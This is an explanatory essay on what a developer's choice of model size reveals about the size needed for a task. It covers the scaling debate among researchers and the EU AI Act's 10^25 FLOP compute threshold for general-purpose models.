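A developer's choice to build a small model is better evidence that the size is enough when the developer has already seen a small model do the job. A company may test an 8-billion-parameter model on its customers' invoices and find that it has no use for a larger one. Its choice is then good evidence that the size is enough for invoices, because the choice depended on the test.

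### Do announced goals change the size?

Developers also name goals for what their models should be able to do, such as working as an automated AI researcher. If they design models to meet these goals, the goals might influence the sizes they choose.

A goal can determine a model's size only if the developer can convert it into a number of parameters, and no developer has published such a conversion for a goal this broad. One way to test whether a goal mattered is to ask whether the developer would have trained a different model with the same chips and a less ambitious goal. Accounts from OpenAI's staff suggest that GPT-4.5's size came from a new cluster and a planned tenfold step, both of which would have been the same with a less ambitious goal. DeepSeek wanted more factual knowledge and trained a larger model, which suggests that a goal can influence whether a developer makes its model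 larger or smaller, even without a stated target.

A developer's goals affect what it trains a model to do more than they affect the model's size. A company that wants an automated researcher can collect research problems, build exercises around them and reward good solutions without changing the number of parameters.

A company's confident statements about a goal are also weak evidence that it knows what the goal requires. Lockwood lists OpenAI's statements in chronological order. In September 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and two months later he said that "we basically know what to go do." OpenAI released a very large model, evidently GPT-4.5, in February 2025 and announced in April that it would withdraw the model. By August, Altman was calling artificial general intelligence (AGI) "not a super-useful term".

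### The opposite mistake

A size chosen to fit a budget isn't evidence that the size is enough or that it is too small. Nearly every developer runs out of money, chips or time at some point, whether or not its model can already do what the developer wants. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a 20% chance that a model is large enough shouldn't fall to 10% when the company admits that it would have trained a larger one if it could.

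This mistake is easy to make when a forecast shows that a better result would cost an impossible amount. *Scaling AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives an example from programming. On the trend at the time, raising the training budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to 75%. A billion-dollar model would reach about 80%, and a trillion-dollar model only 90%.

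The trend correctly described how scores would improve with extra training compute if nothing else changed. But the record scores were already higher than those projections, because users had found more inventive ways to apply existing models. The trend therefore gave no minimum budget for a 90% score, which could have been within reach even if nobody would pay a trillion dollars for it.

### What small capable models establish

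If a model with N parameters can do a task, then N parameters are enough for that task, given the way its developer trained it. The smallest sufficient size must be N or less. Every smaller model that can do the task lowers this upper bound.

Failures give much less information about the smallest size that would be enough. A model with 8 billion parameters may fail because it is too small, or because its developer used poor data or the wrong exercises. To show that no 8-billion-parameter model could do a task, a researcher would have to rule out every method, including those nobody has invented. Limits on how much a model can store give some lower bounds on the size needed to recall facts, but no comparable bounds exist for reasoning.

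The best estimate of the size needed for a given task tends to fall over time. Hugging Face's *AI's Never Just One Thing* points out that several models more than five years old are still widely used, including BERT, which developers use to process text, and OpenAI's CLIP, which matches images with descriptions. Many of these models were among the largest of their day, and training one now would cost at most a few thousand dollars. Their developers could not have learned from the parameter counts that the models would still be useful years later, and users found that out by applying them.

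A model's size is an upper bound on the size needed only for the method used to train it, and that method may include a much larger model. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued in July 2024 that models "have to first get larger before they can get smaller". Ordinary text mixes examples of reasoning with facts, he wrote, so a model trained on it has to memorise a great deal to learn to reason. A large model can rewrite the text into a form that teaches reasoning more directly, and a smaller model can then learn from it. If he is right, a small model's success shows that its size is enough for a developer who has a large model to help, but the first developer to reach the same ability may need many more parameters.

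The bound also covers only the tasks the model has done. Sutskever gave Patel the example of two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and sometimes choose exercises with public tests in mind. A small model's win in a programming contest therefore shows only that its size is enough for that contest. Finding out whether it is enough for a programmer's job requires a separate test, on work the developer didn't train the model for.

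### Those who expect scale to suffice

Some researchers think the present approach will reach human-level ability if developers make everything large enough. If they are right, some affordable size may be enough, but the way a developer chooses a model's size doesn't show which size that is.

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* recounts that before the 2020s most AI researchers were looking for better designs and thought it simplistic to expect every part of intelligent thought to come from scale. Text helped change this view because people can put almost any intellectual challenge into words, so a single measure of how well a model predicts text covers many abilities.

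GPT-3 persuaded many of the rest. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen admits he had expected the gains to fade at about 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion, and its loss still followed the trend. This was evidence because the loss could have been worse than the trend predicted, but it showed only that the trend continued for one more step.

Amodei has held a version of the view since 2017, when he wrote "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He told Patel that clever techniques matter very little and that only about seven things matter much. These include the amount of compute, the quantity and quality of data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at large scale, and methods that keep the calculation stable. He now sees reinforcement learning improving with scale much as pre-training did.

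Amodei's account of the list doesn't include the number of parameters as a separate item. Someone could accept his whole view and still expect a particular 10-trillion-parameter model to fail because its data are too narrow.

*Fermi estimate of future training runs*, a set of rough calculations published online, separately estimates what future developers could afford and how much training human abilities might require, then compares the two, so it doesn't assume that the size a developer chooses is enough. It concludes that there is a reasonable chance that foreseeable runs will be large enough for all but the tasks that are hardest to train. This conclusion is only as reliable as the estimate of what human abilities require, and such estimates differ by many orders of magnitude.

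### Those who deny it

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in "AI scaling myths", a 2024 post in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that there is "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI". They pointed out that scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next word, but users care about new abilities, which follow no known law. They also thought that developers were close to the limit of good training text, and that customers wanted cheaper models more than larger ones. They added that a trend can stop without warning, as the rise in processor speeds did in the 2000s.

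Their point about scaling laws has held up well, but some of their other evidence is out of date. They wrote that language models did poorly on tests of learning unfamiliar tasks, which is no longer true of the leading models. They doubted that developers could find much more text than the 15 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 3, but DeepSeek trained its 2026 models on more than twice as many. They noted that the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were cheaper, and presumably smaller, than the ones they replaced, but by late 2026, open models with up to 3 trillion parameters and outside estimates for closed ones suggested that sizes were rising again.

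The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, argued that companies had invested about half a trillion dollars in the idea that more data and chips would produce AGI, and that the idea had failed. The performance of finished models is the right kind of evidence, and none available by then was widely accepted as AGI. But the investment figure overstates the size of the test, because most of the money went to chips, buildings and other uses. Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4.5 suggest that its training run cost roughly $390 million, less than a thousandth of the total. The result applies to the models companies had trained by early 2025, with the methods of the time.

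Another objection is that models learn much less from each example than people do. In *Will scaling work?*, Dwarkesh Patel's dialogue between a believer and a sceptic, the sceptic says that models reason poorly even after training on more text than a person would see in 20,000 years. If that much isn't enough, far more may not be either. The believer replies that performance has improved consistently over eight orders of magnitude.

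Amodei accepts that the difference is real but guesses that it won't matter. He told Patel that a model starts from random numbers while a child starts with a brain shaped by evolution, so pre-training has to do part of evolution's work. Sutskever takes the difference more seriously. He says that models generalise "dramatically worse than people" and doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, though he expects it to have some effect.

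Lockwood argues on economic grounds that GPT-4.5 showed giant models aren't worth the trouble. He helped support very large training clusters at Microsoft before joining VAST, which sells data systems for AI, and he describes his account as a mixture of fact, extrapolation and opinion. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, so he infers that it needed 15 times as many chips. If GPT-4o ran on one eight-chip server, GPT-4.5 would have needed 120 chips to answer a single request. At about the same time, OpenAI's first reasoning model impressed people far more, and Lockwood thinks the company trained it on a smaller and older machine.

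The estimate of 120 chips is rough because it assumes the same profit margin on both models and depends on which prices he compares. At launch, GPT-4.5 cost 15 times as much as the standard version of GPT-4o for output tokens but 30 times as much for input tokens, and the higher ratio would give 240 chips. His claim about the reasoning model's cluster relies on release dates and on what Microsoft and OpenAI didn't announce.

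He also has data on about two dozen commercial training runs, which suggest that developers now prefer to train medium-sized models for hours or days rather than giant ones for months. He doesn't identify the developers, so the pattern may not apply to the few companies that train the largest models. His evidence supports the view that, in early 2025, better training methods gave more benefit per dollar than more parameters, but it doesn't show that larger models would stay a poor investment once those methods had spread.

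The two sides also mean different things by scale. Amodei counts reinforcement learning and better data as part of it. Sutskever told Patel that he wouldn't use the word "scaling" for the growth of reinforcement learning, and would instead ask whether it was the most productive use of the compute. So a very capable model trained with both a larger network and new methods would fit Amodei's view, but it wouldn't refute someone who denies that scale alone is enough.

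Training a far larger model with the 2020 method and enough data would help settle which of these views is right, but nobody outside the companies can run that experiment. The companies have no commercial reason to run it, because a better method would give them a better model for the same money. The progress since 2024 is strong evidence against the suggestion that scaling had already stopped producing better models, but it is much weaker evidence of what scale could have done without the improvements in method.

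### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have also had to pick a number without knowing how much training a given ability requires. The EU AI Act's *Article 51* (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. This classifies the model as having systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties.

The EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP was based on the computation used to train the leading models at the time. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, and puts the cost of a training run that large at tens of millions of euros. TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time* reports a similar explanation from a Commission briefing. According to the Commission, lawmakers hadn't discussed whether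 the threshold would cover particular models such as GPT-4 or Google's Gemini. None of these explanations identifies a dangerous ability that appears at 10²⁵ FLOP.

The threshold also doesn't correspond to any one size. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10²⁵ FLOP would train a dense model with about 290 billion parameters. With 8x sparsity and 120 tokens per active parameter, it would train a model with about 940 billion total parameters. By the 6ND rule, pre-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold. Post-training also counts towards the total.

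The cost of crossing the threshold was already modest when the law passed. Using 10²⁵ FLOP on H100 chips costs about $11 million to $21 million, assuming 40% utilisation and $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark noted that many companies had already spent more than $10 million on a training run, while very few had spent $100 million. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected.

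Later counts support him. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reported about 30 publicly available models above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025, and two above 10²⁶. It forecast 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. Its database leaves out many less prominent models, so the true number may be higher, although the EU's rules wouldn't apply to models offered only outside the EU. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) projected 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it hadn't committed to doing so.

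The law lets the European Commission change the threshold, but there is one reason to raise it and another to lower it. The Commission wants the threshold to keep singling out the most advanced models. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so three years of growth would call for a threshold of about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But Article 51 also mentions better algorithms, which let a developer reach the same ability with less compute. At the 2.7-fold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, matching a 10²⁵ FLOP model three years later would take only about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. A regulator concerned with a fixed level of ability would therefore lower the threshold to that figure. The two thresholds differ by a factor of about 2,500.

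A compute threshold still has practical advantages. A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, but can't test the model's abilities until it exists. JOLT Digest's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal commentary, argues that regulators should choose the measure with care, but that rules for selected models need clear criteria because a test with several qualitative parts would create too much uncertainty. Exceeding the threshold also creates only a presumption, which a company can contest with evidence about its model, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. A threshold can therefore identify models that deserve closer examination, but it can't show that a model above it is dangerous or that one below it is safe.

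Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year would meet it from 2025 to 2028, so a regulator could plan for a fairly steady workload. But companies seldom publish the compute used in their largest runs, so the threshold would be hard to determine. A model could also stop being covered because a rival had trained a larger one, even though its own capabilities hadn't changed.
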